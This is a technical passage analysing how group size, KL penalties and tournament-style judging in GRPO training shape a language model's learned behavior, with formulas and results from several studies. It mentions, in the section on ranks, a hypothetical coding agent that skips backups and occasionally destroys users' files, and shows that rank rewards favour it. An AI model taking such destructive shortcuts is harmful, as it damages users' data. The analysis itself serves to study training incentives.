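The pull of the KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model, and Vojnovic and Yun calculate where it balances the preference. For two behaviors and groups of two, the condition is $\gamma x(1-x)=\beta(x-x_{\text{ref}})$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's share of the winning behavior. Solving for $x$ gives

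$$x=\frac12\left[1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}+\sqrt{\Big(1-\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^2+\frac{4\beta}{\gamma}\,x_{\text{ref}}}\;\right]$$

They cite 0.04 as the default weight in TRL, a widely used training library. Some recent recipes use 0.001.

| Win rate | Weight 0.04, starting at 50% | Weight 0.04, starting at 1% | Weight 0.001, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 62% | 2% | 95% |
| 60% | 91% | 80% | 99.5% |
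| 100% | 98% | 96% | 99.9% |

Whether a rare behavior spreads depends mostly on whether the preference gap $\gamma$ exceeds the penalty weight $\beta$. If it does, the preferred behavior ends with a share of at least $1-\beta/\gamma$, however rare it was at first. If it doesn't, a rare behavior stays rare. At a penalty weight of 0.04, a rare behavior needs a win rate above 52 percent to spread. At 0.001, it needs only more than 50.05 percent, so even a very slight preference is enough.

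With the same penalty, larger groups shift the model further toward the better behavior. If two behaviors start out equally likely and rewards are noise-free, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives the better one a final probability of 99.96 percent in very large groups, compared with 98 percent in pairs. As the model settles on one behavior, the standard deviation of its rewards shrinks, and dividing by it strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. The standard deviation shrinks less when the judge is noisy. If the judge's errors follow a bell curve, a behavior that wins 51 percent of its contests would settle at about 69 percent in very large groups, compared with 62 percent in pairs.

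Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) maximizes the average reward minus the same kind of penalty, but its final preference depends on the size of the reward margin. Once training converges, the probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If two behaviors start out equally likely and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.04, a consistent reward lead of 0.01 gives the better behavior 56 percent of answers, and a lead of 0.1 gives it 92 percent. GRPO with pairs gives it 98 percent in both cases.

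Part of this contrast comes from the penalty. Vojnovic and Yun show that, where training settles, GRPO's penalty behaves like the KL divergence with the two models swapped. That version heavily penalizes nearly abandoning something the reference model does often. With the usual KL divergence, a behavior that wins 60 percent of the time would end at 99.3 percent instead of 91 percent.

Without a KL penalty, every entry in the table becomes 100 percent. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the general reason for ordinary rewards, which is that the objective without the penalty is linear in the policy's probabilities, so putting all the probability on the best answer maximizes it. The penalty makes the optimum keep some probability on everything the reference model can produce. Many recipes now train without the penalty, and in those, how far a slight preference grows depends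 mainly on the length of the run.

### When preferences run in a circle

With three behaviors there may be no winner to settle on. Behaviors A, B and C from the earlier example all average 5, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a preference gap of $1/9$. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the three shares, the idealized update gives

$$\frac{d\log a}{dt}=\frac{b-c}{9},\qquad \frac{d\log b}{dt}=\frac{c-a}{9},\qquad \frac{d\log c}{dt}=\frac{a-b}{9}$$

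The right-hand sides sum to zero, so the product $abc$ never changes and the shares cycle around an even three-way split. If the model starts with half A and a quarter each of B and C, C grows first, as before. Once C is common, B overtakes it, and then A overtakes B. Each share swings between 19 and 50 percent, and a full cycle takes roughly 100 units of time. The average reward stays at 5 throughout, so these shifts don't appear in the reward curve.

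The shares also circle under an ordinary softmax policy, but at a less even pace. The loops close only if the steps are infinitely small. With finite steps, the rescaling after each update shrinks the product $abc$, and the shares spiral outward until one behavior becomes too rare to be sampled. If that behavior is A, B then displaces C. Which of the three equally good behaviors survives would depend on timing and luck.

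A KL penalty makes the spiral turn inward if the steps are small enough. With an even reference model and a penalty weight of 0.04, one full turn near the center shrinks the swing to about 2 percent of its previous size, so the model quickly settles on a mix. With a weight of 0.001, about 91 percent of the swing remains after a turn.

Full cycles are probably uncommon. Right-or-wrong rewards can't produce them, because ranking behaviors by wins then gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. A scorer that always gives the same answer the same reward can't produce them among single answers either, because the rewards put those answers in a fixed order. A cycle requires behaviors that cover answers of varying quality, with nearly equal average rewards but differently shaped reward distributions, and the same loop has to hold on enough prompts. Any other preference that separates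 the behaviors by more than a few percentage points of win rate would probably end the loop first. A partial cycle, in which one style replaces another without any gain in reward, seems more likely.

### Why common solutions crowd out rare ones

Growth can also reduce variety among answers that deserve the same reward. Suppose a model solves a math problem by one valid method in 30 percent of its answers, by another in 20 percent, and gets the rest wrong. The idealized update raises both methods' shares by the same factor, so when the success rate reaches 99 percent, they are about 59 and 40 percent, still in a ratio of three to two.

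In an ordinary softmax policy, the more common method gains faster because its update is multiplied by its own probability. At the same success rate, the formula from Sinha and colleagues gives shares of 82 and 17 percent. They conclude that such collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. Their formula supports this only while some other answer earns a lower reward, because otherwise every advantage is zero. As the wrong answers disappear, the gap between the two methods grows ever more slowly.

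Sampling explains the multiplier. Yu and colleagues show that GRPO's zero-sum advantages do not directly change the logit of an answer missing from the group. As the logits of sampled correct answers rise, the missing answer can lose probability even if it is correct. Shared parameters may still raise its logit, but only to the extent that it resembles a sampled answer.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, looked for this effect in a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They trained on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. The trained model did much better than the original when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem,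 but worse when each had several hundred.

### Group size and what gets lost

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update leaves out a rare kind of correct answer. If the success rate is $p$ and the rare kind has probability $\tau$, a group of $G$ contains both right and wrong answers but none of the rare kind with probability

$$(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G$$

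Suppose the model solves a question half the time, and a rare method produces one success in ten ($\tau=0.05$). Training then rewards only the common methods in 45 percent of pairs, 71 percent of groups of four, 66 percent of groups of eight, 44 percent of groups of 16 and 19 percent of groups of 32. The share is highest at intermediate sizes because pairs often provide no training signal and large groups usually include the rare method.

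They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model at five group sizes, without a KL penalty. The table gives its average scores on six mathematics tests, where a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The last column gives the average drop in log-probability per token, after training, for 1,263 correct answers that had been unusual for the original model.

| Group size | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Drop for unusual correct answers |
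|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

Groups of eight lost the most variety. Pairs kept the most, but their single-attempt accuracy was one to three points lower. This pattern resembles the hump in the formula, although the formula doesn't predict the group size at which variety is lowest.

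The formula is also an incomplete explanation, because it counts the updates that miss the rare method without weighing them against the updates that include it. With right-or-wrong rewards and a single question, the average update points toward a higher success rate at every group size, and larger groups move the model faster along the same average path. Differences in the final mix of methods must therefore come from chance, from how far each run has moved along that path, or from effects between questions.

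How far training moves the model clearly matters. When Plyusov and colleagues kept groups of eight but lowered the learning rate by about a third, the score over 256 attempts rose from 64.1 to 69.2 percent, and single-attempt accuracy rose slightly, to 37.8 percent. They link the variety that groups of two preserve to slow change, since so many pairs give no learning signal. A simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, is consistent with this. Small groups kept the original spread of correct answers but raised the success rate slowly, while intermediate groups raised it quickly but concentrated it on a few answers. Only a very large group, of 131,072, did well on both measures.

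Training on one question can also affect answers to others. In another experiment, a small model learned to solve mazes. Each maze had only one accepted route, so there were no rarer correct routes to lose, yet the model's chance of finding the route at least once in many attempts still dipped early in training. Updates on some mazes apparently made the right routes through others less likely.

### Can a KL penalty keep rare solutions?

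In theory, an exactly optimized KL penalty preserves the proportions among correct answers, because equal rewards multiply their reference probabilities by the same factor. The experimental results are less clear-cut. With groups of eight, a weight of 0.001 raised Plyusov and colleagues' score over 256 attempts from 64.1 to 72.0 percent and left single-attempt accuracy almost unchanged. This is a better result than the settled-policy table would suggest for such a small weight, but a run of limited length stops well before the policy settles, so even a weak penalty can matter. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising the weight from 0.02 to 0.10 stopped the decline in the score over many attempts but brought little improvement over the original model.

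*ARMOR* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that ordinary penalty weights still let the model drop valid ways of reasoning, while a weight of 1.0 kept it too close to the reference model to improve. *ARMOR* attributes the loss to the usual direction of the penalty, which discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference model but doesn't penalize abandoning valid ones. Vojnovic and Yun calculate that GRPO's original formula does penalize abandoning valid answers on average. But the trainer estimates the penalty from sampled answers, so once an answer stops appearing in the samples, the penalty no longer directly pushes the model to produce it.

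*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a limited model may be unable to represent the ideal mix. Its experiments used toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Trained with a weight of 0.02 from eight random starting points, they reached 99.6 percent valid outputs, but their average entropy, a measure of variety, fell to 0.23, less than that of a coin flip. The toy model that best covered the target distribution produced valid outputs only 43 percent of the time. A large language model has far more freedom to combine validity with variety, so this result shows a possible failure rather than a likely one.

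### Rewarding what is rare

He et al. propose an "unlikeliness reward", which reduces the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter, with the largest reductions for the proofs the model is most likely to generate. They also tried making several passes of updates over each batch. The first pass pushes common proofs to the clipping limit, so later passes act mainly on the rare ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved while working through them once.

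| Version | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had the stronger KL penalty, so their differences from GRPO don't isolate the effect of the new methods. In the separate run that changed only the penalty, training still failed to raise the probability of the rarest proofs. Training with the unlikeliness reward and two passes raised the probability of the rarest proofs more often than that of the common ones.

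Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that reached the same final outcome. If seven of eight correct answers reach one outcome and the eighth reaches another, the reward becomes 8/7 for each of the seven and 8 for the eighth, which gets the maximum advantage. In a test with four equally good regions on a grid, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The method needs a way to tell whether two answers reached the same outcome, which is easy for grid positions but hard for essays.

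Plyusov and colleagues instead give less weight to groups that are already mostly correct, multiplying all their advantages by $(1-\hat p)^{0.5}$ in most runs, where $\hat p$ is the group's share of correct answers. With groups of eight, this raised the score over 256 attempts from 64.1 to 70.3 percent and single-attempt accuracy from 37.3 to 38.6 percent. Lowering the learning rate alone produced most of the 256-attempt gain, but on tests outside mathematics it matched only 2.0 points of the weighting's 7.4-point gain. The weighting also helped in the mazes, so its benefit can't come only from protecting rare methods within a question.

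None of these three changes to the reward or weighting helps in a group of two. In a mixed pair, normalization cancels any reduction for being common, both outcomes have the same frequency, and a weight based on $\hat p$ is a constant. Two correct answers tie, and He and colleagues deliberately skip these groups before applying their reward. If a trainer kept them, the rarer answer would win every time at full strength, just as the shorter answer does under a tiny brevity bonus.

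One part of Yu and colleagues' method does work when answers are sampled in pairs. It shrinks the advantages of correct answers while the model's success rate is low and leaves those of wrong answers unchanged. The advantages then sum to less than zero, and some of the probability taken from wrong answers goes to answers the trainer did not sample, correct or not. With groups of eight, this change and a gradual shift from easy to hard questions together raised the share of MATH problems solved in 256 attempts from 95.0 to 96.5 percent, about level with the untrained model's 96.3. On AIME 2025, the share rose from 46.7 to 56.7 percent, or three more of the 30 problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose by one to two points on both.

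The reduction in the advantages of correct answers has to be temporary. When Yu and colleagues divided these advantages by ten throughout training, the model kept giving varied answers but could become unstable later, as wrong answers it was too confident in displaced correct ones.

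## The group as a tournament: how comparisons are arranged

A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, and the mean-centered advantage of each answer combines its comparisons with the other seven. Choosing a group size is therefore a way of arranging comparisons. Some trainers also run actual tournaments, in which a judge compares two answers at a time, and the tournament's format can change which behavior is rewarded.

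### Every group is a round robin

Subtracting the group mean from a reward gives the average of its differences from all the rewards in the group, counting the zero difference from itself:

$$r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_i-r_j)$$

In the earlier group of essays with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the best essay leads the others by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. These leads add up to 1.2, and dividing by the group size of four gives 0.3, the best essay's distance from the mean. Vojnovic and Yun write the GRPO advantage in terms of these pairwise differences and express the standard deviation through them too. A group is therefore a round robin, in which every answer is compared with every other once. A group of $G$ answers has $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for a group of four, 28 for eight and 120 for 16.

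Each comparison between two responses counts by its margin, the difference between their rewards. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales all the margins in that group by the same factor. This reduces the result to a win or a loss only in a group of two.

Zhou and colleagues carry the identity over to the gradient. With the leave-one-out baseline, the estimate from one prompt is an average over all pairs of answers:

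$$\hat g=\binom G2^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(r_i-r_j)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big]$$

Each term is the update that the two answers would have produced as a group of two. Such an average over all pairs (or all triples, and so on) in a sample is called a U-statistic. The sample variance is another example, since it equals the average of half the squared difference over all pairs.

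The 28 pairwise comparisons in a group of eight answers are not independent, because each answer appears in seven of them. One outstanding answer wins all seven of its comparisons. The theory of U-statistics, which Wassily Hoeffding founded in the 1940s, can be used to calculate how much information such overlapping comparisons contain.

### Many pairs or a few large groups?

Suppose a trainer can afford 512 rollouts per step. They could form 256 pairs, each on a different prompt, or 64 groups of eight. For $B$ prompts with $G$ answers each, Gong and colleagues give the expected squared error of the gradient as

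$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The term with $c_1$ arises because the ideal update differs from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts can reduce it. The term with $c_2$ is the noise that would remain even if the trainer knew the model's true average reward on each prompt, and it depends only on the total number of answers. The term with $c_3$ is the extra noise from estimating that average from a few rival answers, and it shrinks quickly as groups grow.

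With a fixed budget of $N=BG$ answers, the error becomes

$$\frac1N\left[c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G-1}\right]$$

and it is smallest at the group size given earlier, $G^*=1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. If $c_3$ equals $c_1$, pairs are best. The original formula from Zhou and colleagues lacked the "1 +", because they approximated $G(G-1)$ by $G^2$. With $c_3=c_1$ it would recommend a group of one, which has no rival.

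Gong and colleagues measured the ratios partway through training on five tasks, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ were within about 10 percent of each other on all five. If the two are equal, the sampling noise on one prompt is $c_2/(G-1)$, so a group of $G$ answers is as precise as $G-1$ independent pairs. A group of eight contains 28 overlapping pairs, which together are as precise as seven independent pairs. Seven independent pairs would take 14 answers, and splitting the eight answers into separate pairs gives only four.

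The ratio $c_3/c_1$ varied much more, from 7 to 507. Putting the measured values into the formula shows how far each group size raises the error above its minimum:

| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best size | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 0.3% | 20% | 74% | 420% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 291 | 18 | 73% | 19% | 4% | 0.1% | 10% |
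| Competition mathematics (DAPO) | 507 | 24 | 78% | 21% | 6% | 1% | 4% |

On the two mathematics collections, group sizes from 8 to 64 give nearly the same error, because most of the error comes from $c_2$, which group size doesn't affect. Pairs are clearly noisier on these collections. On base conversion, where updates differ more between prompts relative to the sampling noise, pairs do as well as groups of eight.

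The formula covers mean-centered advantages and plain gradient steps. Gong and colleagues leave division by the standard deviation, the KL penalty and the Adam optimizer to later work. The formula also measures only the noise around a fixed target. That is enough with mean-centered advantages, which favor the same behavior at every group size. With GRPO, the target changes with group size. In the essay example, going from groups of four to groups of eight turned a preference for steady essays into one for variable essays. The group size with the least noise may therefore not produce the preference the trainer wants.

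### Adapting the group size during training

The best group size shifts during training, so Gong and colleagues estimate it at the start, again at steps 25 and 50, and every 50 steps after that. Each time, they sample a separate pilot batch, estimate $c_1$ and $c_3$ from it, and use those estimates to set the group size. In the competition mathematics run, a pilot batch had 32 answers to each of 32 prompts, four times as many answers as a normal step.

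$c_1$ is hard to estimate because it is small compared with the noise in the pilot. An unbiased estimate can be zero or negative, in which case the formula gives an unlimited group size. Gong and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uncertainty, which discourages large groups unless the pilot clearly supports them. This "pessimistic" rule gave a lower average gradient error than both simpler estimators in 27 of the 30 combinations of pilot size tested.

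They then compared full training runs with fixed group sizes:

| Training data | Adaptive size | Best fixed size | Worst fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three synthetic tasks and GSM8K (five runs each) | 64.38% | 63.73% ($G=4$) | 57.95% ($G=64$) |
| Competition mathematics, ten tests (one run) | 45.14% | 44.47% ($G=64$) | 40.81% ($G=4$) |
| Code, averaged over eight attempts (one run) | 38.06% | 37.55% ($G=16$) | 36.95% ($G=8$) |

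The best fixed group size in the first row is the worst in the second, and vice versa. A trainer who carried a setting over from one task to the other could lose four to six points, which the adaptive rule avoids. The rule's 0.67-point lead over the best fixed size is less convincing, because single runs probably vary by more than that. In the competition runs, groups of 32 scored about three points below groups of both 16 and 64, a dip that the error formula can't explain. The pilots also took 7 to 10 percent of the training time, and the fixed-size runs received nothing to offset this.

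### When a judge compares two answers at a time

Trainers often have to rely on a judge's scores for essays, travel plans and research reports. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that these scores bunch together as a model improves, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9, while the judge's inconsistency stays about as large as the differences between answers. They therefore ask the judge to compare two answers side by side, once in each order, because judges tend to favor the answer in a particular position.

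A full round robin, which *Pref-GRPO* used for its images, takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. A knockout takes only seven, because every match eliminates one answer, but it is more likely to place a strong answer low. Suppose an answer wins each match with probability 0.7, independently of the others. In a knockout, it gets past the first round 70 percent of the time and wins all three rounds only $0.7^3\approx34$ percent of the time. In a round robin, it wins more than half of its seven matches 87 percent of the time.

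If the reward is the number of matches won, the first round matters a great deal. The champion has three wins, the other finalist has two, the losing semifinalists have one each, and the four answers that lose in the first round have none. After normalization their advantages are +2.02, +1.07, +0.12 and −0.83, so even a good answer gets a negative advantage if it loses its first match.

Even with a perfect judge, a knockout tournament ranks the answers below first place poorly. In a randomly drawn bracket of eight, the second-best answer is in the same half as the best answer three times in seven, so it can't reach the final. One time in seven, it meets the best answer in the first round and gets the same rank as the worst answer.

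Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by seeding. The model writes one answer by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares the other seven with it. The results determine the draw, with the highest seed facing the lowest. They compared this format with four others by training a model to plan trips in groups of eight. Two judges then compared its plans with reference plans from stronger models:

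| Format | Comparisons | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | | 16.4% |
| Each answer against one reference answer | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss: three rounds, opponents with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination: out after two losses, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

All five formats clearly helped, but their ranking is much less certain, because with 250 test requests each win rate has a standard error of about three points. Zhang and colleagues also note that the seeded knockout beat the round robin in searches for places, by 69.9 to 66.3 percent, and suggest that seeding filters out noise. That category has only 50 requests, so the gap amounts to about two of them.

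In the main experiment, with groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached 41.8 percent, while ordinary GRPO, which scores each answer separately, stayed at 16.4 percent. Part of that gap may come from what the judges saw rather than from the tournament, because the knockout judge also read the reasoning and tool calls, while the GRPO judge saw only the final answer.

### Repeated knockouts

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeat the knockout with a new random draw each time and add up the wins, so that the result depends less on any one draw. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, with eight reports in each group. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family compared the reports during training and also graded the final test.

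| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score at step 600 | Score at step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, normalized item by item (GDPO) | 8 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Round robin | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 knockout | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 knockouts | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 knockouts | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 knockouts | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 knockouts | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that tournaments beat both separate scoring and the round robin. Their main result, a 4.5-point lead over the round robin at step 1,100, comes from a variant in which the judge picks two winners out of four. But each setting was run only once, and the results are erratic. Three knockouts lead at the earlier checkpoint and finish last at the later one, though a third draw should not make the ranking worse than two. With swings that large, a lead of four or five points is weak evidence, especially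 when it compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single round-robin run. Separate scoring had also caught up with the round robin by step 1,100.

Comparisons also slowed training, which took about 11 hours to reach step 600 with separate scores, 60 with one knockout and 89 with the round robin. A single knockout needs one fewer judge call than separate scoring, so the number of calls can't explain why it took longer. But each comparison requires the judge to read at least two long reports, and a round can't start until the previous one ends.

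Comparisons are also not always more accurate than separate scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested how well judges pick the best of four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate scores reached 26.2 percent on the paper's measure of recovery, while a full round robin reached 12.3 percent and used more than twice as many tokens. With GPT-5, on only 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8 and 68.6 percent. In another of the paper's tests, forcing the judge to choose between two answers brought large gains. The paper concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the judge and the task.

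Two studies outside training suggest where formats with fewer comparisons lose information. *HumorRank* (2026) ranked nine models by how funny their answers were. The agreement between two judges' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.89 with all 36 pairs per prompt to 0.86 with 12 pairs and 0.81 with 8. The top place and the bottom two stayed the same, so the changes were in the middle. Those rankings also pool many prompts, whereas a training group gets a single tournament. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) used tournaments to choose one of eight answers to chess problems. In a test of whether moves were legal, single elimination, double elimination and Swiss pairing came within 2.4 points of each other. A knockout works well for finding one winner, but training also uses the places below it.

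### Ranks preserve the preferences of a pair

Zhang and colleagues assign rewards by rank in equal steps, from 1 for first place to 0 for last, and then normalize them. A group of eight answers therefore always receives the advantages ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. The standard deviation is the same for every group of eight, so dividing by it doesn't affect what the model learns to prefer.

If the ranking is complete and accurate, an answer's expected advantage depends only on $w$, the share of contests it wins against the model's other answers, with a tie counting as half a win:

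$$\mathbb{E}[A]=\sqrt{\frac{12\,(G-1)}{G+1}}\;\Big(w-\tfrac12\Big)$$

For a pair, this is $2(w-\tfrac{1}{2})$, which equals the earlier formula, $2w-1$. A larger group only raises the factor in front, from 2 to 3.06 for a group of eight and toward 3.46 as the group keeps growing. Training on ranks therefore rewards frequent winning at every group size.

When GRPO uses scores, larger groups correct some of the preferences that pairs produce, but this correction is lost when it uses ranks. The steady essay, which has the lower average score, has $w=0.55$. In a group of eight, it gets −0.12 with scores but +0.15 with ranks. The coding agent that skips backups, and occasionally destroys a user's files, has $w=0.725$. In a group of 64, it gets +0.08 with scores and +0.77 with ranks.

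Ranking answers and ignoring the judge's margins may be worthwhile when those margins are mostly noise, as Zhang and colleagues found for travel plans. It works poorly when a few failures are far worse than the rest, because the last-place answer gets the same penalty however bad it is.

### Top-heavy prizes and risk

Counting knockout wins, as Yang and colleagues do, leads to different preferences. Suppose the judge is accurate and an answer beats a share $u$ of the model's other answers. To win one match it must be the best of two, to win two matches the best of four, and to win all three the best of eight. Its expected number of wins is

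$$u+u^3+u^7$$

Raising $u$ from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.21 wins, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.89. In a round robin, both improvements add the same number of wins.

This is enough to reverse the outcome for the essays. In a knockout of eight, with ties settled by a coin flip, an essay scoring 1.0 wins 2.16 matches on average, one scoring 0.6 wins 0.79 and one scoring 0.5 wins 0.16. The variable kind averages 0.96 wins and the steady kind 0.79, so the steady essay's expected advantage is −0.08. A ranked round robin with the same judge, essays and group size gives it +0.15. Repeating the knockout makes the results less random, but the top essays still get a disproportionate share of the wins.

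Economists have studied the same effect in promotions and sales contests, where pay depends on a person's rank and not directly on their output. When most of the money goes to the winner, contestants have a reason to gamble, and the strength of that reason depends on the number of rivals. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and a behavior averages one standard deviation below the model's usual answers. If its quality varies as much as theirs, it wins 24 percent of single contests against them. If it varies three times as much, it wins 38 percent, and no amount of variation can raise that above one half. In a knockout tournament of eight, the more variable version wins the tournament 22 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a usual answer. It averages 0.87 wins, almost exactly the 0.875 of a usual answer, so the extra variation makes up for the lower quality.

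Unlike a worker, a language model can come to take risks without deciding to, because training raises the probability of whichever behavior wins more often, whether or not anything in the model represents the contest. Other parts of the economic theory apply less well to models. Its central problem is how to set prizes so that workers make an effort they would rather avoid, and a model has no comparable reason to limit its effort unless the trainer adds one, such as a length penalty.

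### Selection pressure

Genetic algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by copying and altering the better ones. Many choose parents by tournament, drawing a few candidates at random and making the fittest a parent. Larger tournaments make selection stricter. The first row of the next table gives the winner's average lead over the population mean, in standard deviations, when fitness follows a bell curve. The second row gives the matching figure for GRPO, which is the gain in average reward per unit of step size from a small update of the idealized kind described earlier.

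| Tournament or group size | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, only the winner breeds | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | unbounded |
| GRPO, every answer gets an advantage | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

The rows start at the same value because, for a group of two, both figures equal half the average gap between two answers. As the group grows, the breeder's pressure keeps increasing, while GRPO's levels off because normalization fixes the overall size of a group's advantages. A larger group can only make those advantages match quality more closely.

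Noise in the scores shrinks every figure in both rows by the same factor. If the scorer's errors have standard deviation $s$ and true quality has standard deviation $\sigma$, that factor is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$, or 0.71 when the two are equal. A breeder can compensate with larger tournaments. With this much noise, eight candidates give a lead of 1.01, about as much as four without noise. GRPO can't get past 0.71 at any group size, so the trainer has to reduce the errors themselves, for instance by averaging several judgments of each answer.

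With an accurate judge and eight answers, the same measure is 0.86 for ranks from a full round robin and 0.68 for win counts from one knockout. The knockout therefore provides about four-fifths of the round robin's push toward better answers with a quarter of the comparisons.

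## What training runs show when group size changes

Several teams have each trained one model with different group sizes, and their results disagree. In one experiment, training with groups of two worked nearly as well as training with groups of 16. In another, models trained with groups of two scored up to 5.6 points lower than those trained with groups of eight. A third team recommends groups of several hundred. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team held fixed while changing the group size.

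### Pairs against groups of 16

In the best-known test of training on pairs, Wu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with a right-or-wrong reward. They trained two of the models on each of two sets of about 7,500 questions. They trained the third, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's answers, on only one of the sets. Every run went through its questions ten times, so a run produced 150,000 rollouts with pairs and 1.2 million with groups of 16. They reported that pairs kept 98.1 percent of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5 percent of the rollouts and 21 percent of the training time.

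Averaging their five test sets gives these scores, in percent:

| Model and training questions | One attempt, before training | One attempt, pairs | One attempt, groups of 16 | 32 attempts, pairs | 32 attempts, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
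| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO questions | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO questions | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 59.7 | 57.9 |

Comparing final performance makes pairs look slightly better than they are, because it includes what the models could do before training. Pairs achieved 94 percent of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy that groups of 16 did, and 85 percent for the distilled model. Groups of 16 also scored higher in 19 of the 25 single-attempt comparisons, so the deficit for pairs is small but fairly consistent. With 32 attempts per question, pairs scored higher in 14 of 25 comparisons.

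The largest exception is the distilled model on the AIME 2025 competition, where it solved 56.4 percent of the problems at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of 16, and 46.8 percent after training with pairs. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems. On the same test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH did better with pairs, scoring 38.9 percent compared with 34.2 percent with groups of 16. When that model trained on the DAPO questions instead, its single-attempt score on another competition, AMC 2023, was lower with pairs, at 64.8 percent compared with 69.7 percent with groups of 16.

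In the longer run where pairs overtook groups of 16, Wu and colleagues replaced silent groups only for the pairs. Groups of 16 can also be silent once a model answers most questions correctly, so replacing those might have improved their results too. The run is a good argument for using pairs with resampling to save time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

In the main experiment, both versions used 512 rollouts per update, split into either 256 pairs or 32 groups of 16. The pairs needed an eighth as many rollouts to cover their questions, so they had only about 290 updates, compared with about 2,340 for the groups of 16. Wu and colleagues compensated by raising the learning rate for pairs eightfold. The Adam optimizer moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of gradient size, so both versions could move about equally far from the starting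 model.

### Why did pairs do so much worse elsewhere?

Kim trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one of the models Wu and colleagues used, on the same MATH questions. Kim's model scored 5.0 points lower on MATH-500 with pairs than with groups of eight, while Wu and colleagues' scored 1.0 point lower with pairs than with groups of 16.

The reward can't explain this, because Kim's accuracy reward for MATH is also two-valued. Partial credit on GSM8K could have hurt pairs there, but all three models trained on MATH also did worse with pairs. The number of rollouts can't explain it alone either, because both experiments gave pairs proportionally fewer. Kim's runs took 3.3 to 4.0 times as long with groups of eight as with pairs, about what we would expect if every run saw the same prompts.

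The learning rate, which Kim kept at $10^{-6}$ for every group size, is a better candidate explanation. If the listed batch of 16 per device counts rollouts, as it does in the TRL library that Kim used, training with pairs took a quarter as many updates as training with groups of eight, so the weights would have moved only about a quarter as far. If the batch instead held a fixed number of prompts, the number of updates was the same, but each update with pairs used a quarter as many rollouts.

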